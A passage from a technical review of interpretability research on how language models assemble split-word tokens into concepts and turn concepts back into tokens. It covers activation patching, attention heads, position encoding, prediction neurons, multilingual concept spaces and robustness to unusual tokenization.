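After `_show` and `n`, the most likely next token is `ights`, as though the n were the start of *nights*. The bad splits of *shown* and *median* leave only one letter at the last position, where the model has to assemble the word. In ordinary text, a complete word such as *show* also usually needs nothing added to it. These splits look sensible to a person because they contain the familiar words *show* and *media*.

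Canonicity also tracks the model's behaviour across the whole collection of words. Among the 20% of splits with the highest canonicity, the model's top next-token prediction matched the one for the unsplit word 78% of the time, compared with 24% among the lowest 20%. Layer 30 was a good place to measure canonicity because similarity between hidden states tracked similarity between predictions most closely there. Canonicity therefore partly reflects the model's prediction of the next token, not just its representation of the word. Busigin and Pinter acknowledge that a model could also represent a split word correctly but in an unusual way, and get a low score.

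### Pairs that share a fragment

To separate the roles of attention and the MLP, they paired two splits that shared a fragment, one that the model reconstructs well and one that it reconstructs badly.

Some pairs of words share their last fragment. The model reconstructs *poor* well from `po` and `or` (0.91) but does badly with *error* from `err` and `or` (0.48). At the last position, both runs start with the embedding of `or`, so any later difference there must come from the first fragment, and only attention can bring it in.

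Other pairs share a first fragment. The model reconstructs *folder* from `fo` and `lder` (0.94), but not *food* from `fo` and `od` (0.51). Attention can read the same information from `fo` in both runs, so the difference must come mainly from how the network processes `lder` and `od`. The attention outputs still differ somewhat, because the current token affects how strongly each head attends to `fo`. Busigin and Pinter found an average cosine similarity of 0.95 between the layer 1 attention outputs of such pairs, compared with 0.74 for words with different first fragments.

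They then used activation patching. For example, they copied one component's output at `or` from the *poor* run into the *error* run and let the model continue. If the component carries what makes the word *poor*, the final state in the *error* run should move towards that of *poor*. They report this as the share of a gap that the patch closes:

gap closed = (s_patched − s_failed) / (s_successful − s_failed),

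where each s is the similarity to the state for the unsplit word *poor*. In one set of measurements, the averages over pairs with the same ending were 0.44 for the unpatched failed run, 0.69 after the patch and 0.91 for the successful run. The patch therefore closed 0.25 / 0.47, or 53%, of the gap.

| Pair | What differs | Attention output of layer 1 | MLP output of layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *poor* and *error* | First fragment | 53% | At most 28% |
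| *folder* and *food* | Last fragment | 1% | 53% |

There were over 6,000 pairs of each kind. No attention or MLP output in layer 0 had any effect in the pairs with the same ending, and no other component in any layer matched the effect of layer 1's attention. These results agree with Kaplan and colleagues' finding that attention to earlier fragments is unusually high in layers 1 and 2 but not in layer 0.

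The patches also made the model's top next-token prediction match the one for the unsplit source word more often. In pairs with the same ending, copying the attention output raised the match rate from 3.5% to 27.6%. In pairs with the same beginning, copying the MLP output raised it from 1.9% to 26.8%. Copying outputs from unrelated words had almost no effect.

A control for what attention does in ordinary text used pairs of short phrases such as *the cat* and *a cat*. It needed a slightly different measure because a phrase has no single-token version. Copying the layer 1 attention output closed 6.2% of the gap between the phrases, compared with 50.8% for split words under the same measure, so the early transfer is much more important for split words. However, *cat* means the same thing after *the* and *a*, so the control doesn't establish that the mechanism is limited to parts of words. Pairs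 such as *Michael Jordan* and another Jordan would be a closer test of grouping in general.

The 53% for the MLP is harder to interpret than the 53% for attention. In the *folder* and *food* pairs, the MLP's output depends on both the last fragment and the combination. Copying it into the *food* run could therefore help just by bringing in information about `lder`, which later layers could combine with `fo`. One could test this by copying the MLP output at `lder` from a run in which a different fragment came before it. In the pairs with the same ending, copying the MLP output of layer 2 closed 28% of the gap even though the last fragment was identical, which is some evidence that the MLPs do more than process the last fragment. But the copied output may also include part of what attention had just delivered.

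The words in these pairs had no surrounding text, but context may not make much difference this early in the model. The layer 2 probe for successful reconstruction was trained only on words presented alone, yet it ranked a good reconstruction above a bad one 91% of the time for other words in Wikipedia sentences. The same approach worked less well in deeper layers, where more information from the preceding text had reached the last fragment.

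### What three heads copy

Much of the attention effect comes from three of the 32 heads in layer 1. Copying the output of head 27 alone closed 17% of the gap, and copying the outputs of heads 24 and 28 together closed 7%. Copying all three closed 39%, far more than the 24% expected if the effects simply added up, so the heads reinforce each other.

The information is almost entirely in the value vectors, which the heads extract from the first fragment. Exchanging the attention weights, or the vectors that determine them, had a negligible effect. At this stage, *poor* and *error* therefore differ in the content that the heads copy from the first fragment, not in how strongly the heads attend to it.

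The copied signal points slightly towards the embedding of the whole word, with an average cosine similarity of 0.053, compared with −0.01 for the other heads. This is small, but random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.016 of zero. A much higher similarity would be surprising, because a value vector extracted from `po` can't contain any information about `or`. It can only point towards something that *poor* shares with other words that start with `po`. The similarity between the three heads' combined output and the whole word's embedding correlated moderately with whether the model reconstructed the word (rank correlation 0.52).

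These heads therefore supply some information about the first fragment, and the model represents the whole word only after later components combine that information with `or`. If the heads had carried a general signal that the two fragments belong together, their output would have differed between *folder* and *food*, but it barely did.

### Passing fragments along in longer words

Busigin and Pinter used pairs of words, up to six tokens long, that differ only in their first fragment. *Anticipation* and *participation*, for example, split into `_ant` and `_part`, each followed by `ic`, `ipa` and `tion`. Longer words take more layers before copying the last fragment's hidden state closes 80% of the gap. The third token adds about three layers, and each further token adds less than one.

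Distance from the end of the word also matters. In three-token words, copying the state after layer 3 was enough when only the middle fragment differed, but when the first fragment differed, it took until layer 5. This fits the examples from Hussein and colleagues in which the state at the end of a name seemed to incorporate the name's tokens from last to first.

Information about `_ant` could reach `tion` directly, or it could pass through `ic` and `ipa`. To find out, the researchers took a well-reconstructed word and replaced the hidden state at a middle fragment with the state from its badly reconstructed partner. The middle fragments are the same in both words, so the swap changes only the information those positions had received from the first fragment. Canonicity at the end of the word fell, which shows that the middle positions pass information along.

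Each middle position had its largest effect within a window of two or three layers, and this window was about one layer later for each successive position in the word. In four-token words, the effect peaked at layer 2 for the second position and layer 3 for the third. The timing was the same in words of other lengths, so it depends on how far a position is from the start of the word.

Replacing the states at all middle positions reduced canonicity by up to 9% in three-token words and 21% in five-token words. These losses are larger than they sound, because even unrelated words have fairly similar states by this measure. In four- and five-token words, replacing all the middle states together caused 1.4 to 1.6 times the total loss from replacing each one separately. The other positions apparently made up for part of the damage when only one was disrupted. Busigin and Pinter suggest that longer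 words need so few additional layers because of these parallel routes.

### How position encoding affects depth

The main tests were repeated on twelve models from eight families. In every model, attention first brought information from the earlier fragment to the last one, and the MLPs' contribution peaked in the same layers or just afterwards. The number of layers this took varied a lot. The table gives the first layer, counting from zero, after which copying the hidden state at the last fragment closed 80% of the gap.

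| Position encoding | Models | Two tokens | Three tokens | Four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | Llama 2 7B, Gemma 2 2B, GPT-J 6B, three Pythia models | 1–3 | 2–5 | 5–6 |
| ALiBi | BLOOM 7B | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| Learned absolute | GPT-2 Large and XL, GPT-Neo 1.3B, two OPT models | 5–10 | 8–14 | 11–17 |

The paper summarizes the rotary models as taking one to five layers, but four-token words took slightly longer.

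A model uses position encoding to keep track of token order. GPT-2 uses learned absolute encoding, with a separate vector for each of 1,024 positions. To read from the previous token, an attention head needs weights that match position 500 with 499, position 8 with 7, and so on. Nothing in the design makes these pairs equivalent, so training has to find a pattern that works for all of them.

Rotary encoding makes them equivalent from the start. Before a head compares two positions, the model rotates the query vector q at the current position by an angle proportional to its place i, and does the same to the key vector k at the earlier place j. The score is the product of the two rotated vectors:

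(Rᵢ q) · (Rⱼ k) = q · (Rⱼ₋ᵢ k).

With rotary embeddings, the attention score for a given q and k depends only on the distance between the two positions, so a head that can link `or` to the preceding token can do so anywhere in the text. ALiBi also gives attention direct access to distance, by subtracting from the score a penalty that grows with distance. Busigin and Pinter suggest that rotary models can therefore bring in the neighbouring fragment in one precise step, while models with learned positions need several layers to compute relative position. They describe this explanation as untested.

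Of the features compared, only position encoding matched the split between the two groups. GPT-J and GPT-Neo use the same tokenizer and trained on the same text, but copying the state after layer 1 closed 83% of the gap in GPT-J and only 4% in GPT-Neo. GPT-J is also larger, but size can't explain the difference, because the much smaller Pythia 410M reached 74%. Still, the models with learned positions come from only three families, and developers changed many things between GPT-2 and Llama 2. Settling the question would require training two models that differ only in position encoding.

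In their weight analysis of GPT-2, Kamoda and colleagues suggested that by studying the first of its 12 layers they may have captured the main mechanism. But in GPT-2 Large and XL, copying the state at the last fragment after layer 1, the second layer, closed only 2.3% of the gap. The smallest GPT-2 wasn't among the twelve models, so it might be different. More likely, its first layer contains heads that are good at finding the right fragments, but the model does most of the combining later.

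### Retrieval or continuous composition

Kaplan and colleagues described the model as retrieving a word from its MLPs. To test this, Busigin and Pinter multiplied the output of the layer 1 MLP at the last fragment by a factor α between 0 and 4. They reasoned that if the MLP acted as a switch, canonicity should jump at some threshold. Instead, it rose smoothly from 0.78 at α = 0 to 0.95 at the normal value of 1, then declined. They conclude that this rules out discrete retrieval, in which the fragments act as a key that selects a stored word.

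The conclusion doesn't follow, because they scaled the MLP's output, not its input, and any lookup would already have happened by then. Suppose the stream at `or` is (1, 0), the MLP looks up a stored vector (0, 1) for *poor*, and the usual state for *poor* is their sum, (1, 1). Scaling the stored vector gives the following similarities to (1, 1).

| α | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
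| Cosine similarity | 0.71 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

The curve is smooth and peaks at 1, like the one in the experiment, even though this imaginary MLP only retrieves. The real network has many more layers after this point, but there's no reason to expect them to turn a gradual change into a sudden one. The published curve is also an average over many words, which would hide sudden jumps if each word's jump came at a different α.

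A more direct test would vary the input. One could take two well-reconstructed words with the same ending, blend their attention outputs in different proportions and see whether the MLP's output switches abruptly from one word to the other. An abrupt switch would be good evidence for discrete retrieval, but a gradual change would not rule out memory altogether. Hazy Research's *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026) describes an MLP that stores facts as pairs of keys and values. For an input q, it returns approximately

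Σ K(kᵢ, q) vᵢ,

where vᵢ is the value stored with key kᵢ and K measures how similar the key is to the input. When q matches one key, that key's value dominates the sum. An input between two keys would produce a mixture of their values, so a memory of this kind can respond smoothly.

Kaplan and colleagues call the lexicon "soft" and say that the model combines several vectors to form a word, possibly in more than one layer, instead of looking it up in a dictionary. The two accounts are therefore closer than Busigin and Pinter's criticism implies.

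Their results conflict on which layers have the important MLPs. Kaplan and colleagues found that the MLPs' role begins around layers 3 and 4. Busigin and Pinter found that zeroing the MLP output of layer 0 or layer 1 did the most damage, while zeroing the MLP output of any single layer after layer 3 hardly reduced canonicity. The damage from layer 0 is unlikely to involve combining fragments, since no information about the first fragment has reached the last fragment by then, so zeroing an early MLP may mostly disrupt the processing of the last fragment. The results for later layers may differ because Kaplan and colleagues chose which outputs to remove separately for each word. If the important layer varies from word to word, removing the same layer's output for all words would have little effect on average. The studies also measured different things, and a state can stop matching a word's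 input embedding but still lead to nearly the usual state at layer 30.

Morand and colleagues found that names are much easier to recover from the last token than random three-token sequences are. This is some evidence for memory, because a rule that combined any fragments equally well would not produce such a difference. However, a network could learn to combine familiar fragments better without storing a separate entry for each word.

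The choice of words limits the evidence on both sides of this dispute. Canonicity requires a single-token version, so Busigin and Pinter could test only words that the tokenizer normally leaves whole. Kaplan and colleagues' MLP experiments also used words with their own tokens, which they misspelled or split. A model would rarely if ever have seen *poor* as `po` and `or` in training, so storing an entry for that combination would have done little to improve its predictions. But Llama 2 always receives *northeastern* as the same four tokens when the word follows a space, so an entry for that sequence would be useful each time the word appeared there. Retrieval is therefore most plausible for words without their own token, and neither study tested the MLPs on those.

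## How late layers turn a concept into tokens

A model that can combine `_n`, `ort`, `he` and `astern` into one concept has to turn that concept back into tokens when it writes *northeastern*. Each token it writes becomes input and goes through all the layers, so this retokenization has to work across several passes. Interventions show that a model can carry a concept towards the output and then write it in the tokens of whichever language the text requires. It is much less clear how the late layers pick each token.

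### Writing *northeastern* in four steps

Suppose that Llama 2 continues "Maine is in the" with *northeastern United States*. The table applies findings about other words to this example.

| Step | Last token read | Token written | Possible process | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `_the` | `_n` | Settle on the word and convert it into its first fragment | Lenses find unwritten multi-token concepts; the conversion is inference |
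| 2 | `_n` | `ort` | Use the word already represented at `_the` | Interventions show this for names copied from earlier text; otherwise inference |
| 3 | `ort` | `he` | Keep track of the word and the place reached in it | Inference |
| 4 | `he` | `astern` | Finish the word | Inference; the earlier fragments may be enough to predict the last |

For step 1, Concept Lens and the Template Lens find multi-token concepts that the model hasn't written. But many of these were intermediate results, such as *black hole* on the way to *event horizon*, rather than the next word of the text.

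The choice of the next token often becomes readable only near the output. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) applies the logit lens to six recent models and records each token's settling layer, the first layer after which the lens's top token no longer changes. In five of the six models, more than half of the tokens settled in the last quarter of the layers. The share ranged from 33% in Llama 3.1 8B to 85% in gpt-oss-20B. These figures cover all tokens, not only those that begin a word, and the logit lens may miss a choice the model has already made.

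In Pythia-6.9B, the first token of a multi-token answer became the top-ranked prediction about ten layers later than a single-token answer did. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this is because the model has to anticipate the rest of the answer. Or converting a name into its first token might take extra layers, which would be evidence of retokenization. But names that need several tokens are usually rarer, so retrieving them might just take more layers. Comparing single-token and multi-token answers that are equally common would help separate these explanations.

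The transformer's design limits how steps 2 to 4 can use the work done in step 1. In layer 13, attention at `ort` can read what the first 12 layers wrote at `_the`, but not what higher layers wrote there. In the same Pythia model, the third token of a three-token answer became readable about 15 layers earlier than the first, so the model can't have copied it from a list of fragments that the upper layers prepared at the first position. If the model did retrieve the whole answer in advance, lower layers must have represented it in a form that the lens didn't translate into the answer's first token.

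Gupta and colleagues also counted how often the tuned lens's top token at each layer matched the final prediction. In early layers, matches were again more common for the later tokens of an answer. The researchers present this as validation, but the count uses the same lens, so it can't rule out a bias in the lens.

### Neurons that complete words

The Anthropic team that coined the term retokenization in 2022 found neurons that seemed to write words fragment by fragment. One neuron in a model's last layer was active on `st` and raised the score of `rag`, the next token in *stragglers* (`st`, `rag`, `glers`). Another was active on `n` and raised the score of `app`, as in *nappies*. The team compared these neurons to extra entries in the output vocabulary, available only when the preceding tokens fit.

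These examples don't establish that the model had represented *stragglers* before it wrote `st`. A neuron that promotes `rag` after `st` only because the two often occur together would have the same effect. If the neuron helps write out a concept, it should be more active at `st` when the context calls for *stragglers* than when it calls for another word with the same first fragment.

### Prediction neurons and suppression neurons

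Lad and colleagues identified late-layer neurons from the models' weights, using an automatic procedure from earlier work on GPT-2. Each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector w to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's current activity. Multiplying w by the unembedding gives the neuron's direct effect on every token's score:

x = w W_U.

The procedure then looks at the shape of this list of effects. With mean x̄ and standard deviation s over V tokens, it calculates

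skew = (1/V) Σ ((xᵢ − x̄) / s)³ and

excess kurtosis = (1/V) Σ ((xᵢ − x̄) / s)⁴ − 3.

High kurtosis means that the neuron affects a few tokens far more than the rest. Such a neuron is a prediction neuron if it mainly raises those tokens' scores (positive skew) and a suppression neuron if it mainly lowers them (negative skew). The table gives invented effects for a vocabulary of ten tokens.

| Effect on scores | Skew | Excess kurtosis | Type |
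|---|---|---|---|
| +9 for one token, −1 for nine | 2.7 | 5.1 | Prediction |
| −9 for one token, +1 for nine | −2.7 | 5.1 | Suppression |
| +3 for five tokens, −3 for five | 0 | −2 | Neither |

All three lists have the same standard deviation, so the classification depends on how a neuron distributes its effect, not on the size of that effect.

Prediction neurons first appear around the midpoint of the network and are most common at about 85% of its depth. They become rarer in the last tenth, where suppression neurons outnumber them. Lad and colleagues place their sharpening stage there. In the best-performing Phi models, nearly 15% of the neurons in a layer are prediction neurons and 25% are suppression neurons, several times the shares in GPT-2 and Pythia.

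The logit lens's predictions approach the final output fastest in the layers where prediction neurons become more common. This suggests that these neurons help form the prediction, but both measurements depend on the unembedding. Early neurons may write their output in coordinates that the unembedding doesn't decode correctly. They would then not be counted as prediction neurons, even if later layers used their output to make one token much more likely.

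Classifying neurons by their weights alone causes a further problem in some of the 16 models. In GPT-2 and Pythia, a neuron's activity is never far below zero, so the sign of its effect is nearly fixed. In Llama and Qwen, the activity is a product of two terms and can be strongly negative, so a "prediction neuron" suppresses the tokens it is classed as promoting whenever its activity is negative.

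### The "-ing" test

Lad and colleagues tested whether prediction and suppression neurons work together, using passages of text, half of which ended with a token ending in *-ing*. They recorded 32 of these neurons at the second-to-last token, where the model predicts the last one. They then used linear probes to predict from this activity whether the last token would end in *-ing*. Some probes used a single neuron, while others used a group, starting with the neurons that had done best alone.

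The best single neurons were suppression neurons, which did about as well as the model's top prediction. Groups of prediction neurons did better than single neurons and sometimes better than the model. Lad and colleagues take this as support for their prediction ensembling stage.

The evidence is weaker than it looks. A probe with many inputs will usually beat a probe with one, so the groups should be compared with equally large groups of other neurons from the same layers. It also isn't very surprising that the probe beats the model, because the probe only has to choose between two classes and training sets its threshold for that choice. The model has to rank one token first among tens of thousands, and might rank *walking* just behind *home* in a context where either would fit.

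The test also doesn't isolate retokenization. Common words such as *going* are often single tokens, so the neurons may only reflect that the grammar requires an *-ing* verb. A more direct test would use fragments such as `rag` after `st`, then remove the neurons and check whether the model could still complete *stragglers*.

### Heads that copy tokens and heads that copy words

There is better evidence of whole words influencing the output from attention heads that copy earlier text. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht and colleagues told the two types of head apart by taking a head's output from just before a repeated name and inserting it into a run without the first copy. The concept copying score is the average increase that this causes in the probability of the name's second token, c₂:

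concept score = mean[P(c₂ | inserted output) − P(c₂)].

For the token copying score, they replaced the name with random tokens and measured the effect on the first of these, r₁:

token score = mean[P(r₁ | inserted output) − P(r₁)].

If a head has a high concept score, what it writes before the name begins still affects the model's output one token later. This is the closest evidence for step 2 in the *northeastern* example, where something represented at `_the` would have to help produce `ort` after the model has written `_n`. Heads with high concept scores are concentrated somewhat before the middle of the network, so their output is available to most layers at the next position. This fits the limit on what attention can read. Token-copying heads are more scattered and more common in late layers.

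The researchers also measured where the heads attend, weighting attention by the length of the value vectors because heads often attend strongly to tokens from which they copy little. In Llama 2 7B, a head's token score correlated at 0.63 with its attention to the next token to copy, and its concept score correlated at 0.44 with its attention to the last token of the name. The division isn't perfect, since the head ranked third for token copying also attended to `ane`, the end of *windowpane*.

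In the word-list experiments, which used 1,024 prompts per task, removing concept heads impaired translation, and removing token heads impaired copying nonsense. The model still copied English words accurately after either removal, so it can use either type of head to copy familiar words. The difference between the two types was smaller but still present when every word was a single token, so word length doesn't fully explain it.

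Llama 2 began to paraphrase after Feucht and colleagues removed the 32 heads with the highest token scores. They chose 32 because it was enough to cause paraphrasing without stopping the models from copying altogether. Llama 2 left out a phrase, changed *comments to* into *comments on*, and moved some of the other words. It still wrote *opalescent* correctly, although this word probably takes several tokens. Llama 3 8B, asked to copy a short Python loop, rewrote it as a list comprehension, a more compact way of building the same list.

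The paraphrases are good evidence that output can pass through concepts, because the model preserved the meaning while changing the tokens, but they don't show that output normally takes this route. When *northeastern* has already occurred in the text, an intact model could copy it with token heads alone, finding `ort` after the earlier `_n`, then `he`, then `astern`. When the model recalls the word from memory, there is no earlier copy for either type of head to read.

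### Writing one concept in several languages

Translation helps separate concepts from tokens, since the same concept usually needs different tokens in each language. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, followed the hidden state at the last token of a prompt through models trained mainly on English text. They found three phases, which they called input space, concept space and output space. In the first, the state was far from the embeddings of output tokens. In the second, in the middle layers, they could decode a correct next word, but the English version had a higher probability than the version in the prompt's language. In the third, the state moved into a region specific to the prompt's language. They concluded that concept space lies closer to English than to other languages.

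Their experiments used single output tokens. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) tested longer, open-ended text and again found that models make decisions in a space close to English, regardless of the input and output languages. When the researchers blended the representations of a fact in two languages, the answer stayed correct and only its language changed. Neel Nanda's objection that English tokens may rank highly because they have larger unembedding vectors applies to evidence from decoding, but not to this result.

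A shared space doesn't require mainly English training data. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) describes a GPT-2 model trained on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese. Its middle layers still shared representations across languages. The paper calls this sharing a fundamental property of the architecture, a strong conclusion to draw from one small model. Across several mixtures of training languages, the study found that early and late layers were mostly language-specific, and that the circuits for determiners (words such as *the*) remained largely separate for each language.

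Interventions test more directly whether a model can write a shared concept in a new language. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of 80 concept heads from a prompt that asked Llama 2 to translate the word for *child* from Spanish into Italian. When they inserted these outputs into a prompt for translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese, the model wrote the Chinese word for *child*. They also tested function vector heads, which convey which task to perform. Inserting these heads' outputs from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian prompt made the model translate the German word into English. This suggests that concept heads mainly determine which concept the model writes, while function vector heads mainly determine the language. The researchers reinserted the concept heads' outputs for every new token, so the experiment doesn't show that the model would keep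 track of the concept by itself from step 1 to step 4.

Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) used a stricter measure of success in *When Meanings Meet*, accepting only the complete output word. Checking only the first token could hide mistakes, since *organ* and *organizer* may begin with the same one. In their example, the model has to translate the Estonian word *seelik* (*skirt*) into French. The researchers take the hidden states for *mill* from prompts in other languages, such as one that translates *molino* from Spanish into English, and average them. They insert the average at the last token of *seelik*, from a chosen layer upwards. If the model writes *moulin* (*mill*), it has expressed the inserted concept in French.

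The full experiment used 256 pairs of nouns, with English, Russian and Chinese as output languages. It tested 26 versions of EuroLLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, saved during training. The main averages excluded English and both languages of the altered prompt. For most language pairs, the model produced the inserted word at least as accurately as it did in ordinary translation, from early in training.

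The inserted average can't contain the output word's exact spelling if none of the source languages uses that spelling. But for Chinese output, the sources included Cantonese, which shares many written words with Mandarin. Russian output is a cleaner test because the related source language, Polish, uses a different alphabet.

Körner and colleagues also checked translations by hand and found that some of the apparent gains came from clearer meaning, not better translation. The French word *coin*, for example, means *corner*, but the unaltered model often copies such words into English unchanged. Averaging over other languages can remove this ambiguity. The model must still turn the concept into a word, but higher accuracy after the insertion doesn't mean it does this better.

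These experiments don't locate the conversion in the late layers. Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, looked for neurons that move hidden states into and out of the shared space. For the output side, they averaged a language's hidden states at each layer to find the centre C of its region. They scored neuron i by how much its contribution αᵢvᵢ moves the state towards that centre:

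score = mean[cos(h + a + αᵢvᵢ, C) − cos(h + a, C)],

where h is the state entering the layer and a is the output of its attention. In Llama 3 8B, the highest-scoring output neurons were mostly in the last layer. The researchers searched for them only in layers 21 to 32, so the result shows where they are concentrated within that range, not that such neurons are absent from earlier layers.

The activity of output neurons also depends on the language. For the top 100 output neurons, the correlation ratio, which measures from 0 to 1 how strongly activity depends on whether a sentence is in the target language, was 0.40 for Japanese and 0.19 for Italian. Disabling output neurons disrupted how hidden states moved towards the language's region. This is causal evidence for part of the conversion from concept to tokens, but it doesn't show how the model chooses the right fragments for a Japanese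 word.

In the study's question-answering experiment, disabling 1,000 input neurons, 0.2% of the total, lowered answer scores by 0.49 for Italian and 0.41 for Dutch, compared with 0.04 and 0.03 for random neurons. The losses were smaller for Japanese (0.15) and Korean (0.06). The larger losses for Italian and Dutch are surprising because Tezuka and Inoue found that these languages start out closer to English, so they should need less help to reach the shared space. The neurons may affect question answering in some way other than by moving states between languages.

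### Why output assembly is harder to test

The evidence for how models group input tokens is considerably stronger than the evidence for how they turn concepts into output tokens. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* traced the combining of fragments to particular attention and MLP outputs, and found the same two-part process in twelve models. No comparable result connects a concept to the late-layer components that determine its second or third fragment. Copying heads and translation experiments show that whole concepts influence the output, and studies of prediction neurons show which late components can raise a token's score, but the link between the two is still mostly inferred.

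Part of the difficulty is that the model reads each fragment it writes as input. At `he`, its early layers can combine `_n`, `ort` and `he`, and its late layers can then predict `astern` because that fragment usually follows them. The model could therefore finish the word without using any representation of *northeastern* from before it wrote `_n`.

Activation patching is also less informative near the output. When researchers copy an early hidden state, the rest of the network has to process it, and they can compare the result with the state for the unsplit word. A state copied from one of the last layers may already contain the prediction of `ort`. Inserting it will change the output without showing whether the model derived `ort` from the whole word or from `_n`.

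A better experiment would insert the same concept in the middle layers and then remove late components one at a time. The model would express the concept both as a single-token word and as a word of several tokens, perhaps in another language. Removing a component that specifically helps with retokenization should make the model worse at predicting the later fragments of the longer word but have little effect on the single-token word. The experiment would also need a control with the same fragments already in the text but no inserted concept. If removing a component does as much harm there, the component may only be completing a familiar sequence.

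## Splitting text differently and adding words to the vocabulary

If a model rebuilds words from fragments, it should be able to handle fragments that its tokenizer doesn't normally produce, and the vector for a rebuilt word should work as a new vocabulary entry. Experiments partly support both predictions. When English text is split in unusual ways, some models lose little accuracy and others lose a lot. The losses are larger in many other languages.

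### Accuracy on unusual splits

In alternative splitting, researchers feed a model the same text cut into tokens other than the tokenizer's usual ones. For example, ` cat` can reach a model as one token, as a space and `cat`, or as `_c` and `at`. The number of possible splits grows exponentially with the length of the text. The text itself stays the same, so any change in the answer must come from the split. (The papers call this manipulation retokenization, but it has nothing to do with the conversion of concepts into output tokens in late layers.)

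In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks without further training. They split each prompt either at random into more tokens than usual or into single characters. The table shows what share of its normal score each model kept on average.

| Model | Random split | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
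| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

These averages slightly overstate how well the models did because they don't subtract what guessing would score. On the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, Llama's accuracy fell from 86.2% to 67.0% with random splits, so it kept 78% of its score but less than half of its lead over the 50% expected from guessing. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, OLMo fell from 85.4% to 36.4% when it read single characters. Most of those questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%.

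Non-standard splits lower scores more in other languages. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) tested models on six tasks in 27 languages. Llama 3.1 8B lost an average of 23.8% of its score with random splits and 41.0% with single characters. These losses were about twice those in the English study, although the tasks differed. Qwen3 8B lost 11.4% and 16.1%, and Gemma 3 12B lost 9.9% and 20.9%.

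The losses were largest in languages whose words the tokenizer already breaks into many tokens, even though always reading a language in fragments should give a model more practice at combining them. These languages also tend to have less training text, which could equally explain the larger losses. Fine-tuning on alternative splits of English alone made the models more tolerant of such splits in other languages too, so at least part of the skill seems to be general rather than memorized from familiar fragment sequences.

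### When another split works better

Zheng and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B did better on some tasks when text was split differently from its tokenizer's usual way. Splitting text into single characters raised its accuracy from 66.5% to 73.5% at counting letters, and from 68.6% to 82.9% at choosing the right description of a piece of code. The largest gain was in adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers. Llama's tokenizer groups digits from the left, so 8492079913 becomes `849`, `207`, `991` and `3`. Grouping from the right gives `8`, `492`, `079` and `913`, which matches how we group thousands and millions, and it raised accuracy from 36.5% to 70.2%.

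The model must keep some information about the fragments it received, at least for letters and digits. None of these changes would help if the early layers converted every split into the representation of the usual tokens and discarded the rest.

### Reading correctly but replying badly

These tests all used models trained to follow instructions. Base models, which are trained only to continue text, replied to character-level prompts with strings such as "I aam glade tio hear". Zheng and colleagues nevertheless argue that base models understand the words. When asked to repeat an oddly split word and correct any typos, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 90.8% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 92.0%. When given a misspelled word and a correctly spelled word split in an unusual way, they identified the misspelled one 48.2% and 55.8% of the time, respectively, compared with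 50% for guessing.

The researchers propose that both versions recognise the word but treat the unusual split as a misspelling. A base model continues in the same style, while an instruction-tuned model has learned to reply fluently whatever the prompt looks like. To test this, they fine-tuned a small Llama base model on instructions and responses. When they left out the template that separates the two, the share of common English words in its replies to character-level prompts fell from 79% to 7%.

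So a nonsensical reply doesn't prove that a model failed to group the fragments. But passing the repetition test is only weak evidence that it did group them, because a model could copy the word one fragment at a time without combining the fragments.

*Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (Jain, Day and Can, 2026) describes a test that is harder to pass by simple copying. OLMo 2 7B read a Wikipedia passage in an alternative split, then predicted the same passage in its usual tokens. For example, it had to work out from `_c` and `at` that the next token was `_cat`. Reading the first copy lowered the average surprisal from about 2.5 nats per token to 0.06, which is like raising the probability of each correct token from 8% to 94%. Saved versions of the model show that this ability grew gradually during pretraining.

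The researchers also compared hidden states at the end of programming prompts. Over training, the states for alternative splits moved closer to the state for the usual split in the early and middle layers, but further from it in the last layer. They describe this as sensitivity that remains at the output. However, their "last layer" differs from the one before it only by a normalization step, and their measure doesn't adjust for vector length, so the increase in distance may partly be a change of scale.

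The instruction-tuned OLMo failed more often on the programming problems with alternative splits than with typos. Jain and colleagues suggest that the model did better with typos because they led it to more varied solutions. A simpler explanation is that typos altered the prompts less, since they changed one letter in a selected token and appeared only in the written description of each problem.

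### What accuracy can't reveal

A model could achieve high accuracy on unusual splits by processing them in several ways. It could combine `_c` and `at` at the second fragment within a few layers, as the research on detokenization suggests, or leave them separate until a later position attends to both. Recognising a few words may be enough to answer a multiple-choice question. Even the passage-copying test can't show whether the model combined the fragments when it first processed them or only when it had to predict `_cat`.

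*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* therefore looked inside three models as they read single characters. It applied the logit lens at every character and counted how many of the prompt's usual tokens turned up:

R_ℓ = |T ∩ P_ℓ| / |T|.

T is the set of distinct usual tokens, and P_ℓ contains every token that ranks in the lens's top five at any character after layer ℓ. If a question has five distinct tokens and four of them appear in P_ℓ, the score is 80%. The table gives the score at each model's best layer for ARC-Easy and for CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge.

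| Model | Test | Normal accuracy | Change with characters (points) | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | ARC-Easy | 96.8% | −3.5 | 96.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | CommonsenseQA | 80.7% | −5.9 | 96.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | ARC-Easy | 95.6% | −2.3 | 75.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | CommonsenseQA | 85.3% | −9.1 | 59.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | ARC-Easy | 88.6% | −35.8 | 72.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | CommonsenseQA | 73.9% | −33.4 | 57.7% |

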